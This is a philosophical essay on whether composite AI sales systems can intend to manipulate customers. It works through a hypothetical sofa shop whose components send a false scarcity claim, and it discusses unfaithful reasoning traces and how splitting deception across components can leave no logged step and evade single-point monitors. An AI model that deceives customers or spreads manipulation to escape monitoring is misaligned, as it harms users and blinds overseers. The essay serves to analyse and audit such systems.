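In Anthropic's office shop, the manager and the shopkeeper were the same model with different prompts. Cicero's planner could pass on only a list of orders, but the manager wrote sentences, which can imply more than they state. Andreas argues that language models can infer a writer's purpose from a text. A shopkeeper told "we really need this one tonight" could therefore work out what the manager would welcome and falsely claim scarcity, even if the manager never mentioned it. A log of the instructions would then show a legitimate target and a false message, but no step at which either proposed the deception.

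Whether this is one intention or two depends partly on what counts as the agent. If each session creates its own agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, the manager has an aim and the shopkeeper adopts it. If the agent is the trained model, both sessions express the same dispositions, and only their prompts separate the planner from the language module.

The boundary between planner and language model disappears when one model works out a tactic and writes the message in the same session. Many current models produce a reasoning text before they answer, but this text is too unreliable a record of how they reached the answer to be treated as the planner, with its conclusion as the assigned goal. Millière and Buckner report that the logic of such a text can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and that models have even performed better after training on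 nonsensical reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models changed their answers because of a hint but often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning, though they add that nobody knows how often to expect this by chance.

Anyone with Cicero's logs could compare each message with the orders it was based on. A single model's reasoning may include a plan to mislead that has no influence on the message, or omit one that does. An investigator would have to change the plan, or the internal states that represent it, and observe whether the message changes.

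## Does the intentional stance fit a part or the whole?

The behavioural test requires intervening in the system, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett's approach requires only predicting what the system will do. As Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers*, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent really does have beliefs and desires. We can therefore look for manipulative intent by checking where in a composite system such predictions are reliable.

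### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett uses the word "stances" for his strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behavior from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. But if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance to predict what it will do.

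When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We attribute to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act to satisfy those desires. The beliefs it ought to have are mainly the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, someone who expects a chess computer to protect its rook is taking the intentional stance.

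The strategy can be made to fit even a lectern, which behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to match.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more precise criterion. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If the picture shows regular bars with a few stray dots, we can describe it more briefly as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with a list of exceptions. For many purposes we can just say how common the exceptions are. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are real in this way, as patterns in what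 people do.

### Three descriptions of the sofa shop

Suppose the sofa shop's selector now also reads the customer's last message. Half the customers are nervous about missing out, and they buy most often after the false claim that only two sofas are left. The calm half buy most often after an honest message. Each of the eight drafts still has a 10% chance of containing the false claim, so a nervous customer receives it in 57% of chats. A calm customer practically never does, because all eight drafts would have to contain it.

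We can describe the language module as an agent that wants to write the kind of message people use to sell sofas. This description predicts the subject and tone of the drafts, and once we have some experience with the module, we can also predict that nine in ten will be honest. But it doesn't predict that nervous customers fare worse, because the module writes the same mixture of honest and dishonest drafts for everyone.

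If we treat the planner as an agent, it wants a sale or a newsletter sign-up and has a view about which it is more likely to get. This lets us predict the goal it will assign, but none of the sentences written to pursue that goal. If we treat the selector as an agent, it wants a sale and believes that nervous customers hurry when they hear that stock is short. This lets us predict which draft it will pick from any given set, but not what the drafts will contain.

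Only a description of the whole shop predicts what a nervous customer will hear. The shop wants to sell to her and believes that she will hurry if she thinks stock is short, so she will probably hear that the sofas are nearly gone. The description doesn't predict the exact words, but Dennett says the intentional stance can't do that for a politician's speech either, only predict which side the politician will take. The description also fails to predict the 43% of chats in which no draft contains the claim, because a rational agent with this aim and a free choice of words would make the claim every time.

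We can use Dennett's criterion to compare these descriptions. Suppose a record of 1,000 chats shows only whether each customer received the false claim, and the reader already knows which customers were nervous. If a description gives an event probability $p$, recording that event takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so better predictions make the record shorter.

| Description used to predict the record | Bits needed for 1,000 chats |
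|---|---|
| None: a list, chat by chat | 1,000 |
| The language module's rate: 10% false for everyone | 1,055 |
| The selector's preferences, with an even guess about whether a false draft is available | 500 |
| The whole shop: 57% false for nervous customers, practically none for calm ones | 493 |

The module's rate is worse than no description, because it describes what the module drafts and not what customers hear. The whole-shop description is only slightly better than the selector's. But suppose the module chooses its own tactics and puts the false claim in 60% of its drafts. Recording what the 500 nervous customers heard then takes about 4 bits with the whole-shop description and still 500 bits with the selector's. How much we gain by describing the whole depends on how much the other components differ from our guess about them.

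An engineer could object that the figure of 57% comes from the design stance, because she can calculate it from the components without mentioning what anything wants. Dennett considers a similar objection, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who were brilliant physicists could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. Dennett replies that they would still miss something objective if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

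The engineer could miss the same kind of fact. If she blocks the phrase "only two left", the selector will favour "another customer is looking at this one", if the module drafts it and it sells just as well. Her calculation about the first sentence doesn't cover the second, but the intentional description covers both. She could extend her calculation to every sentence that suggests a shortage, but then she would be grouping the sentences by what they lead a customer to believe.

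### Can a part intend anything?

The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett would reject the descriptions of the components. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", which means ascribing to a part what only the whole can have. They hold that a person thinks and decides, and that it makes no sense to say her brain does, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. They argue that we apply such words on the basis of behaviour. For example, a child who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it shows that she thinks the cat is there, but no part of her brain can behave in this way.

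Dennett's response, *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, defends a weaker use of psychological words. As Bennett and Hacker quote him, a part of the brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, describes this strategy as ascribing increasingly simple psychological properties to the brain. A complex agent can then consist of simpler agents, which consist of still simpler ones, until the parts do something so simple that nobody needs to call it believing.

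Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can say her father is a doctor and point to his office, which no part of a brain can do. They also doubt that such half-beliefs explain anything, since it is unclear whether "sort of" believing something gives a part of the brain a reason to act or only a "sort of" reason. *The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on the dispute, argues that their criticism fails by its own standards.

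The objection works better against the sofa shop's selector than against its language module. The selector only scores drafts, so saying that it "wants" a sale stretches the word. But if we take the language module out of the shop and connect it to a keyboard, it will make statements and answer questions, which are among the things Bennett and Hacker say a part of a brain can't do.

The objection does not favour the whole shop either. Bennett and Hacker think it is also a mistake to ascribe psychological properties to computers, though not a mereological one, since a computer is not part of something that thinks. In their view, a computer no more calculates than a slide rule does. If they are right, we have as little reason to ascribe an intention to the whole as to the selector.

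Dennett's reply is also limited, because breaking an agent into several agents explains something only if each is simpler than the original. A planner that chooses between two goals and a selector that ranks eight drafts each do much less than a salesman. In Anthropic's office shop, however, the manager and the shopkeeper could each have run the whole conversation, so dividing the shop into those two agents doesn't explain the intention of the whole in simpler terms.

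### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room concerns the step from parts to whole. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that read like a native speaker's. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since the man runs one and understands no Chinese.

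According to the systems reply to Searle, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the system may understand Chinese although he does not. Searle responds by having the man memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The man now contains the whole system and still doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the memorised program might understand Chinese even if the man running it does not.

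An argument like Searle's would imply that the sofa shop has no intention to manipulate, because each component lacks either the aim or an understanding of what "only two left" means. The systems reply is right that this doesn't follow, just as an aeroplane can fly although its engines can't. But the reply doesn't show that the shop as a whole understands or intends anything. That takes a separate argument, such as Dennett's argument from prediction.

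In the sofa shop, the equivalent of memorising the rule book would be to train a single network to choose the goal, draft the messages and pick one, so that customers received the same messages as before. On Searle's view, the merged network would have no more intention than the separate components did, while the systems reply implies that the components together already had whatever intention the merged network has. Both sides can agree that the boundaries between components do not by themselves determine whether the system has intentions.

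Bennett and Hacker report a related objection by Searle, who argues that if ascribing thought to the brain were a part-whole mistake, we should be able to correct it by ascribing thought to the whole body, but nobody says "my body thinks". Bennett and Hacker reply that the relevant whole is the human being. For the sofa shop, the relevant whole is less clear. It could be the three components, or the components together with the company that runs them.

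### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A device, in their sense, is a system that we describe by rules from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that we describe by a goal and an environment, on the assumption that it usually takes the best action for that goal and sometimes slips. Orseau and colleagues start by giving the two kinds of description equal odds. They then compare how probable each makes the observed behaviour:

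$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and $M_d$ is the same average over all the devices. The averaging penalises vagueness, because a set of rules that could have fitted almost anything gives a low probability to what actually happened.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the device description fit better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of the agent description. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because even an inefficient route to somewhere hard to reach is difficult to explain by simple reactions.

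To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the sofa shop has eight kinds of customer and the false claim sells best to four of them. We watch the selector in sixteen chats, two with each kind. In each chat it is given an honest draft and a false one, and it always picks the one that sells better to that kind of customer.

Treated as a device, the selector has a separate rule for each kind of customer, and we start with no idea what the rules are. Its first choice with a given kind has a probability of 1/2, and repeating that choice has a probability of 2/3, so the probability of both is 1/3. For all eight kinds, $M_d = (1/3)^8$, or 1/6,561.

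If the selector is an agent, it pursues one of four equally likely goals, including a sale, and slips at an unknown rate. If the goal is a sale and we treat every slip rate as equally likely, the probability of sixteen choices without a slip is 1/17. The other three goals would fit only half the choices and add almost nothing, so $M_g$ is about $1/4 \times 1/17$, or 1/68. The probability that the selector is an agent comes to 99%, because one goal explains choices that would otherwise take eight rules.

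Now suppose that the language module writes one draft in each of the sixteen chats, and all of them are honest. The device description again gives 1/6,561. If each of the four goals favours the false claim with half the kinds of customer, the module serves none of the goals well, and the probability that it is an agent is 3%. For the same behaviour, this probability rises to 99% if we add "keep to the facts" to the list of goals, then falls to 17% if we also replace the eight rules with a single rule for all customers.

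In 160 chats, 20 with each kind of customer, the whole shop might send the false claim to 46 of the 80 nervous customers and to none of the calm ones. The evidence now favors the device description over the agent description by more than a million to one. Under the agent description, slips should be equally common with every kind of customer, but the shop slips only with nervous ones, when it has no false draft to send.

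If we instead say that an agent can choose only among the drafts it has, the shop never makes a mistake and looks as much like an agent as the selector does. This seems the better description, because a salesman who can't always think of a lie is no less keen to sell. But the formula gives us no reason to prefer it. Orseau and colleagues assume that the system and its inputs and outputs have already been clearly identified, and in a composite system, identifying them is part of what we are trying to do.

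### Is the stance too generous?

Critics often object that Dennett's criterion applies even to thermostats, since we can predict one by saying it wants the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepts this and argues that the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree. A thermostat's states are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we give it more ways to learn about the room and act on it, it can do fewer other jobs without internal changes.

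Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline agent because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal. They contrast it with the part of the board-game program AlphaGo that proposes Go moves without searching ahead. That part only reacts to the board, but a full list of its rules would be enormous, while "it wants to win" is very short. So a selector that only reacts to drafts could still be an agent on their account.

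By Dennett's standard of richness, the sofa shop's selector is close to the thermostat, since engineers could retrain it on holiday bookings without changing its design. It has the clearest goal of any component but the poorest beliefs. The language module has the richest beliefs, with far more varied connections to sofas, customers and fear, but in the original example it has no goal of making the sale. Manipulative intent requires both an aim and a grasp of how the message works on the customer, and only the whole system has both.

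*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) raises the same worry about chess computers. It suggests that a chess computer's "beliefs" cover one narrow subject, while a language model has belief-like states on almost any subject and can combine them. It therefore proposes grading belief along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with others.

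The paper also distinguishes deep concepts from shallow ones. Deep concepts, such as nausea, depend on particular mechanisms, while shallow ones, such as belief and desire, depend mostly on stable patterns of behaviour. If intention is shallow, it can be spread over three components. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor would disagree, because Fodor holds that a belief requires an internal representation with the right structure. The shop's "belief" that nervous customers hurry would then have to exist somewhere as such a representation. Dennett thinks that people may well have such representations, but that we can be sure of the pattern in behaviour without being sure that the representations exist.

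### Does intent depend on the observer?

Dennett argues that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. On this view, intent need not depend on who is looking, even though a customer may find it natural to say that the shop wants to hurry her while the engineer sees only scores.

That is a good answer when one description is clearly better than the others. Dennett admits that two descriptions may do about equally well, and that there may then be no fact about exactly which beliefs somebody has. He expects this to be rare with people because their behaviour is so varied. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy: the longer a coded text is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions.

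A sales agent produces a rather short text in this sense. "It wants to sell sofas" and "it wants to alarm nervous customers" fit much of the same record, and telling them apart would require unusual cases, such as nervous customers who buy sooner when calmed. The result of Orseau and colleagues' calculation explicitly depends on what the observer considers possible, as the language module's jump from 3% to 99% showed. Anyone who reports that a component is an agent should therefore also report which goals and rules they considered possible.

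Dennett also says that one pattern doesn't rule out another. The description of the selector, at 500 bits, and the description of the whole shop, at 493 bits, can both pick out something real. On his view, we don't have to choose between them, as we would if intention were a single object in one of the components.

### Training as the designer

Another objection is that the design stance already explains everything, because training designed the selector. Past sales rewarded talk of scarcity, so the selector favours it, and "wanting" adds nothing. (The engineers' own plan would be a poor basis for prediction here, since they neither wanted nor expected false claims.)

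Dennett would not regard an explanation based on training as a rival to the intentional stance. He says the intentional stance works on human beings because evolution designed us. A history of training can likewise explain how a system came to behave like an agent without showing that it isn't one. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* similarly argues that a complete account of a system's algorithm does not make a psychological account redundant. It does accept that training can discredit one kind of evidence. Language models learn from text in which people constantly describe their feelings and wishes, so a sales agent's writing "I really want you to be happy with this sofa" is no reason to think it wants that.

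The two stances can still make different predictions. Suppose a newspaper exposes the trick and nervous customers stop hurrying. A selector that no longer learns will keep favouring the false claim, but an agent that hadn't seen the newspaper would do the same, so this doesn't yet count against the intentional stance. Now suppose a customer writes in the chat that she has read the article and knows the warehouse is full. An agent that wanted the sale and understood her message would try something else. If the selector still favours "only two left", the design stance predicts its behaviour better, and the case for ascribing an intention to it is weaker. If her message makes the language module stop drafting the claim, the shop as a whole still adapts.

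### Behaviour first, then internals

This test depends on what the shop does in an unfamiliar conversation. Friedman and Duede want claims about a model's internals to start from behaviour, and they argue for tests of this kind with a comparison from neuroscience. They say nobody could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. One first has to see birds flap their wings and fly, and can then ask what feathers contribute. Similarly, a researcher who finds a pattern of activity for "stock is short" inside the language module needs to know what the shop does with the drafts before she can ask what the pattern contributes.

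They also explain why such a pattern would be hard to interpret. A person can accept something for a particular purpose without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story in court. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A classifier of a model's internal activity probably can't distinguish them, since both would influence what the model writes. A language module might accept that stock is short because its instructions imply it, without representing it as true. To find out, one would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and compare what the module writes.

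Friedman and Duede suggest varying a model's training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and visible conversation history. They ask for severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. The case of the newspaper reader is a fairly severe test of whether the shop wants the sale and understands the customer, while the case of an ordinary nervous customer is a weak one, because a shop following a fixed rule would send her the same message.

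Their examples treat a language model as a partner in conversation. In a composite system, a planner also sets the model's goals and a selector discards most of what it writes, so tests of the model alone may show little about what customers hear. Friedman and Duede would leave open whether the shop has any mental states, and they warn that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses psychological words more readily, but it too reserves labels such as manipulation for stable patterns that hold across contexts. By that standard, one false message about two sofas would not make the shop manipulative, though repeatedly finding new ways to hurry nervous customers probably would.

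## Can a group intend what none of its members intends?

If the sofa shop as a whole keeps finding new ways to hurry nervous customers, it may have an intention that none of its components has. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that the same can be true of groups of people. In their view, an organised group can make judgments that most or even all of its members reject, and then act on those judgments.

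### The court and the pay rise

The argument starts from a puzzle about courts with several judges. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives the example of a court that has to decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. He is legally liable only if his negligence caused the injury and he had a duty of care towards the victim.

| | Did negligence cause the injury? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
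|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to his own findings. If the court counts the votes on liability, the defendant does not have to pay. If it counts the votes on cause and duty separately and then applies the law to the results, he has to pay, although only judge C thinks he should.

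In another of Pettit's cases, three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. Each will favour this only if they think the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every point has a majority of two to one. If the chair takes a vote on each point and derives the decision from the results, the company gives up the pay rise even though none of its owners wanted to.

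The employees could avoid this by voting only on the conclusion. But if anyone then asked for the company's view on each point, it would be that the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss is bearable, and that the sacrifice is still wrong. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose run into this problem sooner or later, even if they never discuss their reasons, because old decisions have implications for new ones. Many respond by keeping the group's views consistent and sometimes overruling the members, which he calls collectivising reason. (The group can also keep the popular conclusion and give up one of the reasons for the opposite one.)

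Mathematical results underlie the examples. List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a rational group can't in general settle each question by looking only at what its members think about that question, although the members' attitudes taken together may determine everything the group thinks.

### From a verdict to an intention

Unlike a verdict, a group's decision to give up a pay rise is an intention to do something. Each employee may intend to go along with the result after the vote, but none of them wanted it beforehand.

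An AI system could be arranged the same way. Suppose the sofa shop replaces its selector with three language models that each judge whether a customer is nervous about missing out, whether talk of short stock would hurry her, and whether she is unlikely to check. A fourth component takes the majority answer to each question, and it has learned from past sales that the false message about two sofas works when all three answers are yes. If each model answers no to a different question, each would advise against the message, but every question still gets two yes answers, so the shop sends it.

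How often this happens depends on how much the models disagree. If they answered every question at random, the shop would send the false message to one customer in eight. A majority of the models would have advised against sending it in about two-thirds of those cases, and all three would have in 9% of them.

One could object that the fourth component alone has the intention. Its only information about the customer is three answers, so it resembles a court's voting rule, which contains no judgment about the defendant. But the objection has some force because the component, unlike a court's voting rule, learned its rule from sales.

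Critics of List and Pettit also point out that members can vote strategically. Judge A, who thinks the defendant should go free, can vote no on whether negligence caused the injury, so that the court finds it did not and the defendant is not liable. Explaining this verdict by the court's opinion about causes would miss A's aim. The sofa shop's three models have no reason to answer strategically if their training rewarded only correct answers. If it rewarded them for sales, one of them could learn to call calm customers nervous, and that model would be a better place to look for the intention than the group.

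Philosophers still dispute whether group agents exist. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. If a group is only individuals with synchronised intentions, components without intentions of their own would have nothing to synchronise, and the sofa shop could not have an intention as a group.

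### Do a planner and a language module qualify?

List sets three conditions for an intentional agent. It must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both by pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs. He regards success at Dennett's kind of prediction as good evidence that something meets these conditions, but not as what makes it an agent.

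The conditions apply to people, companies and AI systems. List even suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, one that runs on people instead of electronics. In his view, though, the pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, because the agency remains with the individuals even when they act together. A group qualifies only if we can't make sense of its behaviour without treating it as an agent.

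The sofa shop's planner meets the conditions in a modest way, if we treat the rest of the system as its environment. It estimates how chats will end, has a goal that comes from its reward, and can act on these by choosing which goal to assign. The language module has far richer representations. Whether it has a goal depends on whether it merely imitates salespeople or picks its own tactics.

The shop as a whole has states of both kinds, but it does poorly at acting in line with its beliefs. The planner and the selector never receive the stock figures or any sign that the language module has no grounds for its claim. The shop's actions fit its estimates of what sells but have no connection with its stock records.

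A planner that only passes goals down to a language module resembles a minister who decides on a policy and has a press officer write the announcement. The minister and the press officer never vote on the same question, so the judges' problem can't arise between them. List and Pettit's argument therefore gives us little reason to credit the pair with an intention beyond the minister's.

List's own argument about AI does not fill the gap, because it is about the people outside the system. He argues that we can't reduce an AI system's agency to that of its designers, owners or operators. He concedes that he has no mathematical result for this, but says he doesn't need one, because designers only cause an AI system to be the way it is. Members make up a group, so one might suspect that its agency is really theirs. The components of a composite system also make it up, so whether the system has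 an intention beyond theirs is the question that the court raised. The answer depends on how the components are connected.

### When replies come back

In most real systems, the planner and the language model influence each other. In Cicero, the plan limited what the system could write, and the conversation changed the plan. This makes Cicero closer to a group agent than the minister and his press officer are. But Cicero planned afresh each time and had no mechanism for comparing new plans with old promises.

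Suppose a shop tells a customer that only two sofas are left, and the customer comes back the next day to order twelve for a hotel. If the shop never checks its own statements, it takes the order because the planner predicts a sale. If it does check, it has to resolve the contradiction. It could stand by the claim and turn down the order, or take the order and admit that the claim was wrong. Pettit describes the same choice for a group whose views conflict, which can either accept what follows from an earlier judgment or give that judgment up.

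The shop could also say that a large delivery arrived overnight, which would keep its statements consistent and save the sale. So a system can become more of an agent by correcting its inconsistencies without becoming more honest. If the shop reliably found such excuses, the case for manipulative intent in the system as a whole would be much stronger than it is for a single message about two sofas, because the shop would be protecting a false belief against evidence.

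### Whose position does the message express?

A "speaker" such as the press officer can be doing several things. In *Footing*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1979) held that the ordinary notions of speaker and hearer are too coarse for analysing talk. He split the speaker into three roles. As EMCA Wiki, a reference site on the study of conversation, summarises them, the animator speaks, the author chooses the words, and the principal is the one whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the words express. Usually one person is all three. Sidnell, in *Reframing Footing*, finds that Goffman's notion of footing covers a bewildering range of phenomena, but takes this division of the speaker to be its core.

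*Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) illustrates the roles with a press secretary, a speech writer and a head of state. The table adds the sofa shop and Cicero.

| Role | Official statement | Sofa shop: "only two left" | Cicero: a message about its current orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animator | Press secretary | The chat window | The game's message channel |
| Author | Speech writer | Language module, with the selector choosing among its drafts | Language module, with the filters removing some drafts |
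| Principal | Head of state | No component, as far as the claim about stock goes | Planner, which chose the orders |

It is hard to call the language module in the sofa shop a mere mouthpiece, because a mouthpiece speaks for somebody and here the role of principal seems to be empty. The planner's goal is for the customer to buy today, but it has no view on how many sofas there are, so the sentence about stock can't express the planner's view. Goodwin describes the principal slightly differently, as the party who is socially responsible for what is said. On that description, the furniture company is the principal, whatever it believed about the chat.

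For Goffman, the author of an utterance selects its sentiments as well as its words. A planner that passes on "make her think stock is short" therefore shares the author's role with the language module, because it has already selected the sentiment. If the planner passes on only "sell today", the language module selects the sentiments as well as the words.

Some of Cicero's messages had no principal inside the system, meaning that no component was committed to what they said. For example, the language model wrote Cicero's promises about the following year, but no component had adopted them as a plan.

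Goodwin also has a category, the "figure", for a person whose words a speaker reproduces. In a recorded conversation, Chopper quotes Tony, the protagonist of his story, which makes Tony a figure in Chopper's talk. Cicero's remark about being on the phone with its girlfriend fits this category best, with an ordinary human player as the figure. But Chopper presents Tony's words as Tony's, while the person playing against Cicero had no sign that anything was a quotation.

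### A spokesperson who believes every word

Suppose the managers of a tobacco company know that cigarettes cause cancer and hand a new press officer a report that denies it. She believes the report and reads it out. She hasn't lied, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody has.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey explains how the company can make a statement through its press officer. The members of a group sometimes produce a statement together, but far more often the group speaks through a spokesperson it has authorised. On Lackey's account, a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive by stating it. These conditions concern the group's belief and intention, so the company can be lying even if the press officer speaks in good faith.

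A planner in a composite system could likewise manipulate a customer through a language module that has no such intent. Suppose the planner has the stock figures and tells the module, falsely, that two sofas are left. The module has no access to the figures, so it can't check the claim before repeating it to the customer. If planners can have beliefs and intentions at all, this one knows the claim is false and passes it on for its effect on the customer. The planner then has manipulative intent, even though the module that writes the sentence does not.

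The original sofa shop doesn't meet Lackey's conditions, because no part of it that had information about the four hundred sofas influenced the message. It misled the customer without lying to her. It may still have had manipulative intent, since a manipulator may not care whether his claims are true.

As Dunn explains in *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's 2021 book of the same name, Lackey argues about companies in the other direction, from the lie to the belief. If Philip Morris lied about the safety of cigarettes, then groups must have beliefs, because lying requires believing that what you say is false. The argument is persuasive because many people are already sure that tobacco companies lied. It would prove little about an AI system, because people dispute whether the system can lie at all.

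*On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) raises the worry that Lackey's account of groups, taken as a whole, gives groups a way to escape the accusation of lying. It also finds that, on this account, groups are uniquely prone to a lack of self-knowledge. A furniture company could use a similar escape by keeping its stock records away from its sales system, so that no component had the belief that a lie requires.

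Kirk Ludwig's account of proxy agency covers more than speech. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), which draws on it, describes a proxy as someone who intentionally performs an action for a principal in specific social circumstances. For example, an estate agent sells a landlord's property, and a foreperson delivers a jury's verdict. The foreperson has to announce the verdict intentionally but need not agree with it. The estate agent has more freedom and might mislead a buyer when the landlord asked only for a sale. A language module that receives a goal and picks its own tactics is in roughly the same position as the estate agent.

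The comparison doesn't fit a module that only imitates, because a proxy has to act intentionally. Such a module is more like the paper the verdict is written on. A proxy also needs someone with the standing to appoint it. The sofa shop's planner can pass a goal to the language module, but it can't authorise anything to speak for a furniture company. The company does that when it puts the system on its website. On this account, the company is the principal, and the planner is part of the system that acts for it.

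### Thinking spread over a ship

The tobacco company's press officer spoke for managers who knew the truth. In other organised activities, no single person has all the information. To bring a large ship into port, a navigation team has to keep working out where the ship is. Some sailors take the bearings of landmarks, others record them, and someone draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position.

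In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins studied such a navigation team in the US Navy and treated the team itself as a cognitive and computational system. Its abilities depend on the division of labour and on instruments as well as on what each sailor knows. In his own account of the book, Hutchins emphasises that we can't predict a group's cognitive properties from knowledge of its members alone. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a related text by Hutchins, adds that the members' knowledge overlaps, which keeps the team working when one part fails. The sofa shop has no such overlap. Only the selector compares drafts by what sells, and no other component can detect when the draft it selects is false.

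In an example of combined knowledge from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, one person knows only that the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows only that the car is not in the garage. Together they know that Jill has the car, though neither knows it alone. Similarly, in a composite system that sells sofas, one component might represent that customers buy sooner when they think stock is short, and another that the sentence "only two left" makes them think so. Both are needed to conclude that the sentence makes customers buy sooner.

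But if the two people never talk, nobody acts on the knowledge that Jill has the car. On the ship, the crew combines the bearings on a chart and steers by the result. A composite system also needs a way for the combined information to affect what it sends. A selector that has learned from sales provides this, even though it doesn't represent either fact separately.

Navigation is better evidence for shared thinking than for shared intention. The team can work out a position that no single member could, but someone chose the ship's destination. The sailors presumably all intend to get the ship safely into port, and their officers give the orders.

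*Distributed Agency* (2017), a collection edited by Enfield and Kockelman, relates four elements of agency: intentionality, causality, flexibility and accountability. One person usually has all four, but they can also be divided among different people or things. In the sofa shop, the language module causes the false sentence to exist, the selector can send a different sentence when its scores change, and the company is accountable to the customer. We can't infer from these three elements where the intentionality is.

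### If everyone did a little, did anyone intend it?

When agency is spread this widely, it may seem that nobody intended anything. The planner only chose a goal, the language module only wrote drafts, the selector only compared scores, and the engineers only wanted sales. If each of these is an adequate excuse, a developer could remove manipulative intent by dividing a system into enough components.

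Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016) deals with morally good or bad actions that arise from morally neutral interactions in networks of people, programs or both. Floridi proposes that every causally relevant agent in the network should bear full moral responsibility, whatever it intended, unless other considerations override this default. This removes the advantage of splitting up a system. But because the proposal assigns responsibility regardless of intent, we can't use it to determine whether the sofa shop had any.

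Bureaucracies face the same complaint, that so many people handle a decision that nobody makes it. Bernstein (2017) replies in *Agency in State Agencies*, a chapter of the Enfield and Kockelman collection, that agency never disappears from a bureaucracy. Following a decision step by step shows that agency is individual at some steps and collective at others. Doing the same for the sofa shop shows that each component looks blameless when its step is described very narrowly. For example, the selector did compare only scores, but those scores came from past sales that false claims had helped to make.

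A customer can also be misled by accident, as when a warehouse clerk types 2 instead of 400, the website copies the figure, and she hurries to buy. As in the sofa shop, several small, innocent steps have misled her. But the clerk would make the same mistake, and the website would copy it, even if customers stopped caring about stock, so there was no intention to mislead. If that happened at the sofa shop, the selector would drop the false claim once it was retrained on the new chats. The shop sends the claim partly because of its effect on customers, however many components are involved. Dividing up the work therefore does not remove an intention as long as the parts remain connected in this way.

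List (2019) answers the complaint most directly in *Group Responsibility*, arguing that the group itself can be the one that acted and that its responsibility does not reduce to that of its members. But this holds only for groups that are moral agents, and in his later article on AI, List requires a moral agent to be able to judge its choices right or wrong and respond to those judgments. An animal can be an intentional agent without this ability. The sofa shop has no component that judges whether a message is wrong, and no way to hold one back for that reason. At most, it intends to mislead its customers as an animal might intend something, without being a moral agent.

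## Which part should a monitor watch?

An auditor who suspects a sales agent of manipulation can examine its messages, the language module's internal activity, the assigned goals, the planner's scores for rejected options, the selector's discarded drafts and the effects on customers. The elements of manipulative intent may be spread across components, so a monitor that watches only one of these places can miss the manipulation even if it works perfectly.

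### The message text

The text is the easiest evidence to get, because the customer already has it. Anyone can show that "only two left" is false by comparing it with the stock records. A monitor can also look for manipulative tactics without checking any facts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro this way, with another language model checking each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and a false sense of urgency or scarcity.

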